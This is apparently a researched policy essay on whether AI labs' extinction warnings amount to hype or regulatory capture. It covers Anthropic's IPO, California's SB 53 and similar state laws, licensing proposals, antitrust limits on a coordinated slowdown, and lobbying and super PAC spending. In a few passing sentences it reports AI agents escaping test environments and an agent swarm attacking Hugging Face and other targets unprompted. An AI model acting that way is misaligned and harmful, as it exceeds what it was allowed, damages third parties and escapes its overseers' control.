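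Amodei could choose what to emphasize in Anthropic's video for prospective investors. He told them that "we can create an age of miracles" and solve problems that have eluded humanity for millennia, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He also said that the company must manage the technology's risks carefully, but that is much milder than warning of a 25% chance of things going really badly. This counts somewhat against the hype claim, though a critic could answer that Anthropic didn't need to repeat a warning that people around the world had heard in September.

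Financial journalists had treated that warning as a problem for the sale. In *How do you price the end of the world?*, written the week Coxon resigned, Semafor's business desk called the possible end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and wondered how the lawyers would word it.

### How investors and customers responded

Investors bought Anthropic's shares anyway. The company had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share but charged $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while US stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

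Months of extinction talk did not put these investors off. But the 17% rise was not unusual. According to Ritter's figures, new US shares have risen by an average of nearly 20% on their first day of trading since 1980.

Anthropic's success also has more ordinary explanations. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed the company's lead over OpenAI largely to an early focus on business customers. Growth slowed in the third quarter, when revenue rose 45% in three months to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz thought this disappointing by Anthropic's standards and blamed the products. By his account, people disliked several versions of Claude and were impressed by OpenAI's rival model, Astra, which suggests that customers were judging the software by how well it worked.

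Investors reacted badly to one set of warnings. Soon after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay that asked the industry to slow down and said AI models might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Other lab leaders also called for a slowdown. On Monday 14 September, AI-linked shares fell sharply in early Asian trading, according to Reuters' *AI-linked Asian stocks slump after top lab CEOs call for slowing down* (2026). The Nasdaq, an American exchange with many technology companies, fell 1%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

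The fall in share prices seems to count against the idea that frightening people raises valuations, but the executives had also proposed building AI more slowly. An investor in a chipmaker would lose money from a slowdown even if the danger were imaginary. The fall also didn't directly measure the warnings' effect on Anthropic or OpenAI, since neither had yet listed its shares.

Amodei may also have risked little by calling for a slowdown. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, considers his proposals "relatively toothless" and sees no substantive sign that Anthropic is reining in its own models. Amodei did propose giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept such evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. If so, Anthropic can recommend a slowdown without risking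 falling behind its competitors.

None of this measures the effect of extinction talk on sales or valuation. Bode and Scherer argue that alarm about AI feeds the boom, but neither cites a study that measures this. Researchers could test it by describing the same product to two randomly chosen groups of buyers and adding an extinction warning for only one group. Now that Anthropic is listed, they could also check whether its shares rise or fall more than the wider market when its staff issue a warning. A pattern across many warnings would be more informative than a single day's change, because other news also moves share prices.

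Serazio studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies have spent heavily to show AI organizing a book club or writing a child's fan letter. Anthropic's July commercial, which hints at extinction, is an exception. If marketing departments had found that fear sells, we would expect more of it in their advertisements.

### The political price

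Serazio himself calls AI a deeply unpopular technology, and the warnings have hardly helped. After Coxon's post, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the labs as in "full panic". They already feared that the public disliked AI and despised data centres, and now they had to explain AI's benefits amid horror stories about rogue systems. Their worst case was that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. Senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI kill switch.

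Disclosing accidents also attracted regulators. Anthropic and OpenAI reported that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission was responding to specific incidents rather than to predictions of extinction. Still, a company that only wanted to seem powerful would not want investigators to read its internal records.

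A lab can lose customers because of its reputation for caution. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute might lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Other customers may trust the company more because it refused, but nobody has shown which group spends more.

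### Would it be a stupid plot?

Alexander thinks a plot to sell AI by threatening extinction would be too foolish for the companies to have tried, and there is a good case for this. A lab that wants to look powerful can promise to cure diseases, as Amodei's "age of miracles" more or less does, without giving senators a reason to ban its product. A warning about AI in general also advertises every other lab. Believing that superintelligence is near gives a buyer no reason to choose Claude over ChatGPT, unless the warning makes Anthropic seem more trustworthy.

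Companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies, so this doesn't prove that nobody planned one. A better answer for the critics is that the warnings could help labs sell products and raise money without anyone planning it. Serazio says the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", much as Karpf treats hype as a by-product of sincere warnings. People who believe AI could become powerful enough to kill everyone have a strong reason to start working on it before others do. Investors who want to bet on a world-changing technology will look for founders like that, and will find them more convincing because they mean what they say.

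This answer avoids Alexander's objection but drops the accusation of dishonesty. The claim then depends entirely on whether the warnings bring in money, and that may have changed over time. When few people outside the industry were listening, a lab leader could impress investors with talk of extinction at little political risk. Since September 2026 the same words have also reached voters and regulators, who are not prospective investors and can make it much harder for the company to operate.

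## Would regulation based on extinction risk protect the leading labs?

Regulation can benefit the companies it regulates. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, restrict substitute products or fix prices. In return, companies offer politicians votes and campaign funds. A few firms that each stand to gain millions will lobby for these favors, but most customers won't lobby against them because each loses only a few dollars. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which routes US airlines could fly and had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

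Amodei now wants to regulate AI like aviation, and the later history of the airlines shows that demanding safety rules don't have to keep new companies out of an industry. Congress began removing the board's control over routes and fares in 1978. New airlines soon appeared, even though the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went on certifying aircraft and carriers for safety.

### One rule, two companies

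A rule that costs every company about the same to follow can keep small competitors out of a market without banning them. Suppose that tests, auditors and lawyers cost any AI developer $10 million a year. A large developer with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02% of its revenue on compliance, while a small one with revenue of $50 million would spend 20%. If the small developer had been making a profit of $7.5 million a year, it would now lose $2.5 million a year and might close.

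If the rule made a small rival close, the rival's customers would spend their $50 million a year elsewhere. If half went to the large developer, which keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it would gain $10 million, enough to cover its own compliance costs. If a second such rival closed, the large developer would be $10 million a year better off under the rule. It could therefore rationally lobby for the rule despite those costs.

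Many AI start-ups already lose money and depend on their investors' funds, so a well-financed one would survive the cost of regulation. That cost would most hurt developers without rich backers, such as university groups.

An exemption for smaller companies changes the result. If the rule applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the small developer pays nothing and stays open, while the large one pays $10 million and gains no customers. Whether a law protects the leading labs therefore depends first on which companies it covers.

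### Bootleggers and Baptists

Regulation can end up serving an industry even when everyone who argues for it is honest. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. The Baptists wanted less drinking, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws. The bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited from having one day a week without legal competition. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and AI chief executives as the bootleggers.

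The bootleggers-and-Baptists analogy doesn't show that the warnings are wrong, since bootleggers could profit from Prohibition even if the Baptists were right about drink. It also fits some labs poorly, because the campaigners and the beneficiaries may be the same people. Anthropic's founders, for example, came largely from the safety community.

In Yandle's story, the Baptists want people to drink less, whoever sells the alcohol, while the bootleggers only need the legal shops to close. Similarly, if a provision in an AI rule does little for safety but greatly hinders competitors, that suggests the companies it protects helped shape it.

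### The accusations and the replies

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, made the best-known version of the accusation in October 2023. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He thought lobbyists were using that fear to argue for licensing that would badly damage open-source developers. Hinton replied on X that he had left Google to speak freely about the existential threat, which hardly fitted a conspiracy by big technology companies.

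Hinton's reply defends him well, but it doesn't address the claim about lobbyists, who can use a sincere scientist's warning whether or not he likes it. Ng has interests too, since he runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, and many start-ups rely on free models.

Two years later David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic had backed SB 53, California's AI transparency law. Its co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard but Congress was slow, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone.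 He compared transparency rules to labels on food and medicine.

Amodei published his own answer later that month. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and argued that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is a much better reply than the argument about customers, which is weak because the start-ups that buy Claude are not the ones that would train a rival to it. Anthropic may want its customers to do well and still be glad to see potential competitors close.

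Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make a broader accusation in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* They argue that public fear of AI serves the companies' political and economic interests, including "their own regulatory authority". They note that executives who warn of catastrophe also ask for subsidized energy and looser environmental oversight. Subsidies come first on Stigler's list of what industries want, so this could be capture even if no law ever kept out a competitor. Luccioni and LaCroix also argue that policy meant to govern "AI" must fail because the word covers too many unrelated technologies. That objection is weak against the state laws, which define the models they cover by how much computing was used to train them.

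### The licence that Altman proposed

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Altman also proposed independent audits, and tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself and escaping. He said he didn't want to slow down smaller companies or open-source projects. The following week, OpenAI wrote that models below a significant capability threshold should need neither licences nor audits.

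Another witness, the cognitive scientist and OpenAI critic Gary Marcus, also wanted an agency, but he warned the senators that the rules might keep out small companies while doing little for safety. Big companies did not all want a new agency, since IBM's witness opposed one.

Licensing fits the capture claim better than other kinds of rule do. A newcomer would have to satisfy officials before it could earn anything. Those officials would have good reason to be slow, because they would get the blame for licensing a dangerous model but not for a company that never got started. They would probably also rely on the existing labs for expertise.

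Altman's threshold might not have protected small developers for long. Within about two years, anyone could download a model better than the most capable ones of May 2023. If Congress had fixed the threshold at the 2023 frontier, many small developers would now need licences, which the leading labs would already hold. The licensing agency, which Congress never created, could have kept raising the threshold, but only by letting more powerful models go unlicensed.

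### Whom the state laws bind

The three states that have since passed laws on frontier AI require developers to disclose information rather than obtain licences. California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. It classes a frontier developer as large if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

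A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and every few months it must send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. A smaller company that passes the computing threshold has much less to do. Its report on a new model needs only basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. The company must also report serious safety incidents, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish employees who warn about it.

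New York and Illinois modeled their laws on California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard, because developers operate in all three states. The New York terms in the table below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further on audits, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a significant new obligation.

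| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

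People who put the chance of extinction at zero could still support California's law, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

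### Does the exemption defeat the capture claim?

SB 53 requires almost nothing of small companies, and its computing threshold of 10^26 operations alone excludes nearly all of them. An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, so reaching the threshold would take about 70 million hours of chip time. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $140 million. Newer chips can do the same work for less, but a company that can pay a bill of this size can also afford to produce a transparency report.

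The bill's history also counts against capture. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. If the leading labs had written the law to burden their smaller rivals, the threshold should have fallen.

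Companies just above the line, however, bear a heavier burden than the leaders. In the earlier example, compliance costs a developer with $500 million in revenue 2% of that revenue, a hundred times the share that the large developer pays. The legislature also found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law requires them to continue what they were doing, while a fast-growing challenger has to start from scratch. This gives the leaders a real but small advantage, because 2% of revenue rarely decides whether a company survives. The leaders also lose some freedom, because they can no longer quietly ignore their own frameworks.

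Thresholds can also change. California's legislators wrote that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, although the state's Department of Technology has to recommend updates every year. A critic who expects the exemptions to shrink may be right, but that is a prediction about later laws.

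### Open-weight models

An exemption for small developers gives less protection to those that build on open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model on their own computers. Small companies often build on weights that a much larger company has published. If a law leads the larger company to stop publishing them, the small companies have to rent a model, perhaps from one of the leading labs, even though they are exempt themselves.

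SB 53 poses little threat to companies that publish model weights or adapt published models. The law counts publishing a model's weights as deploying it, so a large developer has to produce the same reports as for any other release. But the duty to keep weights secure applies only to "unreleased" ones, so companies remain free to publish. A start-up that adapts a downloaded model also appears to avoid the law's requirements. The law adds the computing used for such changes to the model's total, but a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the law's threshold.

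The rules that Anthropic now wants would be harder on open weights. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough and proposed mandatory outside testing of models above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, similar to the FAA's power over aircraft. His outline mentions no exemption based on revenue. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that his fears "conveniently crush his competition".

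Open-weight developers would find it much harder to pass safety tests than labs that keep their models on their own servers. People who download a model can strip out its safeguards, so a careful tester would have to assume that they will. Nobody can reverse the release once thousands of people have copied the model. Companies would also need strong security to protect their weights, which is difficult to reconcile with publishing them.

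Yandle's story doesn't help much here, because the provision serves both groups. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the worst case would be a copy that nobody could take back, and a sincere campaigner would insist on preventing that. Preventing such copies would also remove the cheapest alternative to Claude and ChatGPT. Whether the protection is worth losing that alternative depends on how dangerous the models are, so we can't settle the question by asking who profits.

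### Would a slowdown freeze the leaders' advantage?

Amodei's September call for a slowdown, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), went beyond testing models before their release. He gave two reasons. Recursive self-improvement had begun to speed up progress since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He thought a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

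He proposed three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order. The first was to give outside evaluators access, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. In the second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. More than 1,100 lab employees had already signed a statement in favour of deliberate pacing, and that statement also drew accusations of regulatory capture, according to The AI Daily Brief.

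How a slowdown affects competition depends on who slows down. Suppose the leading labs are six months ahead of everyone else and agree to work at half speed. If the others continue at full speed, they gain half a month of progress every month and catch up in a year. If the slowdown binds everyone, the others never catch up, and they need twelve months instead of six to reach the point where the leaders are today.

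Amodei plainly wants to avoid losing the lead. He wrote that coordination would give labs time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A critic could read this as an admission of self-interest, but a lab that fears extinction has as much reason to worry about less cautious developers catching up as a lab that wants profit. Anthropic argued earlier in the year that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

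A slowdown might also let the leading labs earn money from each model for longer. Labs now spend enormous sums on models that a rival may surpass within months. But if Amodei is right that AI is speeding up its own development, the lab with the best AI should pull further ahead each month. That lab would then give up more than any other by agreeing to slow down, even if the agreement bound all its rivals.

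In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks that Amodei is sincere but that his proposals "all benefit Anthropic". He says the company was winning the race and wanted the government to require its rivals to adopt the tests and audits it already had. He adds that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would restrain the labs. The government requires banks to accept supervisors and can levy heavy fines, but evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill might end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

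The comparison with Enron is a good argument for giving evaluators legal backing, which Amodei also wants. The complaint about tests and audits is weaker, because any lab that takes a precaution early and then asks for a law requiring it will look as though it is trying to burden its rivals, whatever its reasons. Amodei's June proposal would let the government block Anthropic's releases too, which is better evidence of good faith.

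### The antitrust objection

An agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly may be illegal, even if they have a good reason for it. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause has the form of an agreement to limit output.

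Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead notes that a pause works only if the labs make firm commitments, check on one another and punish those who cheat, and that a plaintiff would use these same facts to prove an illegal agreement. A lab could pause alone without much legal risk, but this would achieve little.

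On 18 September, within days of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint rests almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They don't need to, because a sincere agreement would be just as illegal if they are right about the law.

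Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. His worry is that regulation could reduce the number of competitors, and an exemption would then let those that remain agree on how hard to compete. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

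A cartel would want permission to coordinate, but so would labs that were truly frightened and knew that none of them could safely slow down alone, so we can't tell from the request alone which kind of company is making it. We could learn more from the terms. A general exemption would be far more useful to a cartel than a waiver that covered only safety tests and the pace of training, required officials to be present, and had an end date. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have sought a "broad exemption" from both Congress and federal regulators.

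The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put a question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, though many wanted the authorities to explain what cooperation the law already allows. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought the major developers had shown they couldn't be relied on to avoid the risks, and that the government should regulate them directly.

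Felstead also prefers a statute, though he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. If the law required labs to stop when their models reached certain dangerous capabilities, they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring, so they would need no exemption. Legislators would also set the terms, which makes a statute less attractive to a would-be cartel than a private agreement. Amodei's June proposal is narrower. It would let the government stop a lab from releasing a dangerous model, but as he outlines it, the lab could keep training a more powerful one.

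## What rules have the labs lobbied for and against?

If labs warn of extinction to get rules that shut out competitors, they should want those rules to pass. A lab risks little by calling for regulation in a speech, so its speeches are weak evidence of what it wants. Better evidence is what it asks legislators to add or delete, and which politicians its leaders spend money to elect or defeat.

### Europe's AI Act

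In 2022 the European Union was drafting its AI Act, which puts strict duties on systems it classes as "high risk". Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to find out what OpenAI wanted from the Act. Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials that June and said they worried that general-purpose systems would count as high risk. In September the company argued in a seven-page paper sent to officials that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". It asked them to scrap an amendment covering systems whose output people could mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.

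The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave providers of powerful general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for looser rules, so we can't tell how much difference OpenAI's paper made. OpenAI said it had written the paper at policymakers' request.

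Perrigo's article came out five weeks after Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency and three weeks after he signed the statement on extinction. The article is weak evidence that he was insincere about extinction, though it made him look two-faced. OpenAI wrote the paper before it released ChatGPT, and many of the disputed duties concerned uses such as hiring and exams. A person can fear superintelligence and still think software for drafting exam questions is harmless.

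The lobbying is better evidence against the capture claim. OpenAI tried to avoid strict duties on every general-purpose model, even though those duties would have been hardest on developers with less money. Google and Microsoft did argue for a rule that could hurt smaller companies. They wanted the heaviest duties to fall on whoever applies AI to a risky purpose, rather than on the company that builds the underlying model, which is often larger. A start-up selling hiring software built on GPT-3 would then pay for compliance while OpenAI did not. But warning of extinction would not help a company get this outcome, because it needs officials to believe that the underlying model is safe.

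### The bill that California's governor vetoed

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have put binding safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required these developers to write and follow a safety plan, and it would have let the state sue them before any harm occurred.

Anthropic (2024) told legislators in July that it did not support the bill as written, but would if they made a long list of changes. Under its proposal, companies would decide for themselves what their safety plans contained. The state could punish them for lying about the plans, and courts could hold them partly liable if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop a proposed new agency and extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

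Most of these changes would have made the law easier on other developers as well as Anthropic. Anthropic wanted the state to be able to raise the threshold so that the law covered fewer models. It also wanted to exempt companies that made only modest changes to someone else's model, and warned that the new agency might harm start-ups and independent developers. A lab that wanted to burden its rivals with regulation would have asked for the opposite. But one request, to delete a section on uniform prices for computing power and AI models, does fit the capture claim, because the section might have helped small companies that pay more than large ones. Anthropic said, correctly, that the section had nothing to do with preventing catastrophes.

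Legislators adopted many of the changes. Anthropic (2024) stopped well short of endorsing the bill, but wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It still had doubts about mandatory audits and about the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter written the same day, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI did name three bills in Congress that it supported, none of which would have forced a lab to do anything. One backed the government's AI Safety Institute, another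 widened access to AI tools for researchers, and the third paid for AI education.

Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. Elon Musk, who ran the rival lab xAI and had warned about extinction for a decade, said California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. This limit exempted the smaller companies that regulatory capture is supposed to hurt.

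### Chief executives who dismiss the risk

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely compiled for The Obsolete Newsletter what industry executives had said about extinction. Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company to say explicitly that AI could cause it. If talk of extinction helped the whole industry, we would expect executives throughout the industry to use it.

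Most of the others dismissed the idea. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord that kills us all "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, said AI was "no different than how microwaves work". In 2016 an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". Sundar Pichai of Google came closest to a warning, naming loss of control of the technology as its downside.

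Zuckerberg seems to have thought that fears about AI would hurt his company. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, he met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Metz writes that Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by pushing into AI. This is one executive's judgement, but he made it in private and long before the current argument about regulatory capture.

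Lovely's list is strong evidence against a plot by the whole industry, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a few labs want to shut out their rivals. Nvidia sells chips to everyone, so it would lose customers if regulation closed the smaller labs. Meta had published the weights of its best models, and strict rules might have stopped it from doing so. So both companies would dismiss the risk even if OpenAI and Anthropic were exaggerating it for gain.

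Altman's own record fits the capture claim less well. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023 he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024, while SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision, did not mention extinction. If he had been using the danger to obtain regulation, he would have had reason to raise it that month. A reader of Lovely's article pointed out that Altman's record also fits someone who emphasizes extinction to raise money and drops the subject once it threatens profits. That explanation would support the hype claim but make the capture claim less likely, because it assumes that Altman expected regulation to reduce profits.

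### State laws and attempts to block them

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the White House for federal action to override state rules on AI. Republicans in Congress then tried to include a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a larger bill. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called the ban "too blunt" and urged the White House to drop it, and Congress passed the bill without it, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

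Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's second attempt at an AI safety law, before Newsom signed it in September 2025. eWeek's *Anthropic Feud With the White House Exposes Deep Divide on AI Oversight* (2025) reports that Anthropic "notably stood apart from its industry peers" in doing so. OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already followed comparable federal or European rules. OpenAI and Meta both spoke well of the law after he signed it.

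SB 53 resembles what Anthropic had asked for a year earlier, because it lets companies write their own safety frameworks and gives them 15 days to report an incident. But the law leaves out the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had proposed, which could have cost the company far more than any fine for paperwork violations.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for it while asking for a national law. In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had supported "newly passed laws in several states" that require transparency from AI developers. Only California, New York and Illinois have such laws for frontier models, so it presumably meant all three. Google's and Meta's positions on the New York and Illinois laws are less clear.

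A frightened company and a greedy one might both reasonably want one national law instead of fifty state laws. They differ in what they want while there is no national law. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first large political donation in February, it opposed overriding state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". OpenAI asked California to leave frontier safety to the federal government in 2024, when Congress had passed no binding rules, so in practice this meant having none.

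### Money for lobbying and elections

Anthropic's spending on federal lobbyists has grown quickly. It spent $210,000 in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $1.6 million and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Both spent far less than the largest technology companies, and Meta spent the most. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter on subjects that included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

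Much more money went into elections, largely through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to non-profits that don't have to name their donors.

The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. These four supplied $75 million of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs reported raising. According to Axios' *AI influence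 network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), the network said it had raised more than $140 million, a total that includes affiliated groups.

Brockman said he gave the money in a personal capacity, but many OpenAI employees disliked it. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that some saw the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In June 2026 Brockman told staff that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give the second $25 million that the super PAC had announced. OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC. So critics who say that OpenAI warns in public and fights regulation behind the scenes may be describing different people.

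Meta put $65 million into two super PACs of its own to help tech-friendly candidates for state office, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). One of its groups spent more than $1.2 million on primaries in Texas, where Meta owns data centres, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, said "a growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" threatened American innovation and investment in AI, Quartz reported.

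Public First, the main network on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's parent non-profit, Public First Action, in two equal donations. Anthropic barred the use of the first donation in elections but disclosed this only after a journalist asked, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. News outlets had assumed that the donation would pay for campaign advertisements. Amodei and other Anthropic employees gave about $3.2 million of their own money to the network's super PACs, according to the filings in Citation Needed's *Public First*.

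The restriction matters less than it seems, because tax rules, as usually interpreted, let such a non-profit spend just under half its budget on elections. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on educating the public, it can spend almost as much of other donors' money on campaigns. It has other donors, since it said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, before Anthropic's second gift (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

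### The 2026 midterms

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that they spent $21.3 million on his race, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $13 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

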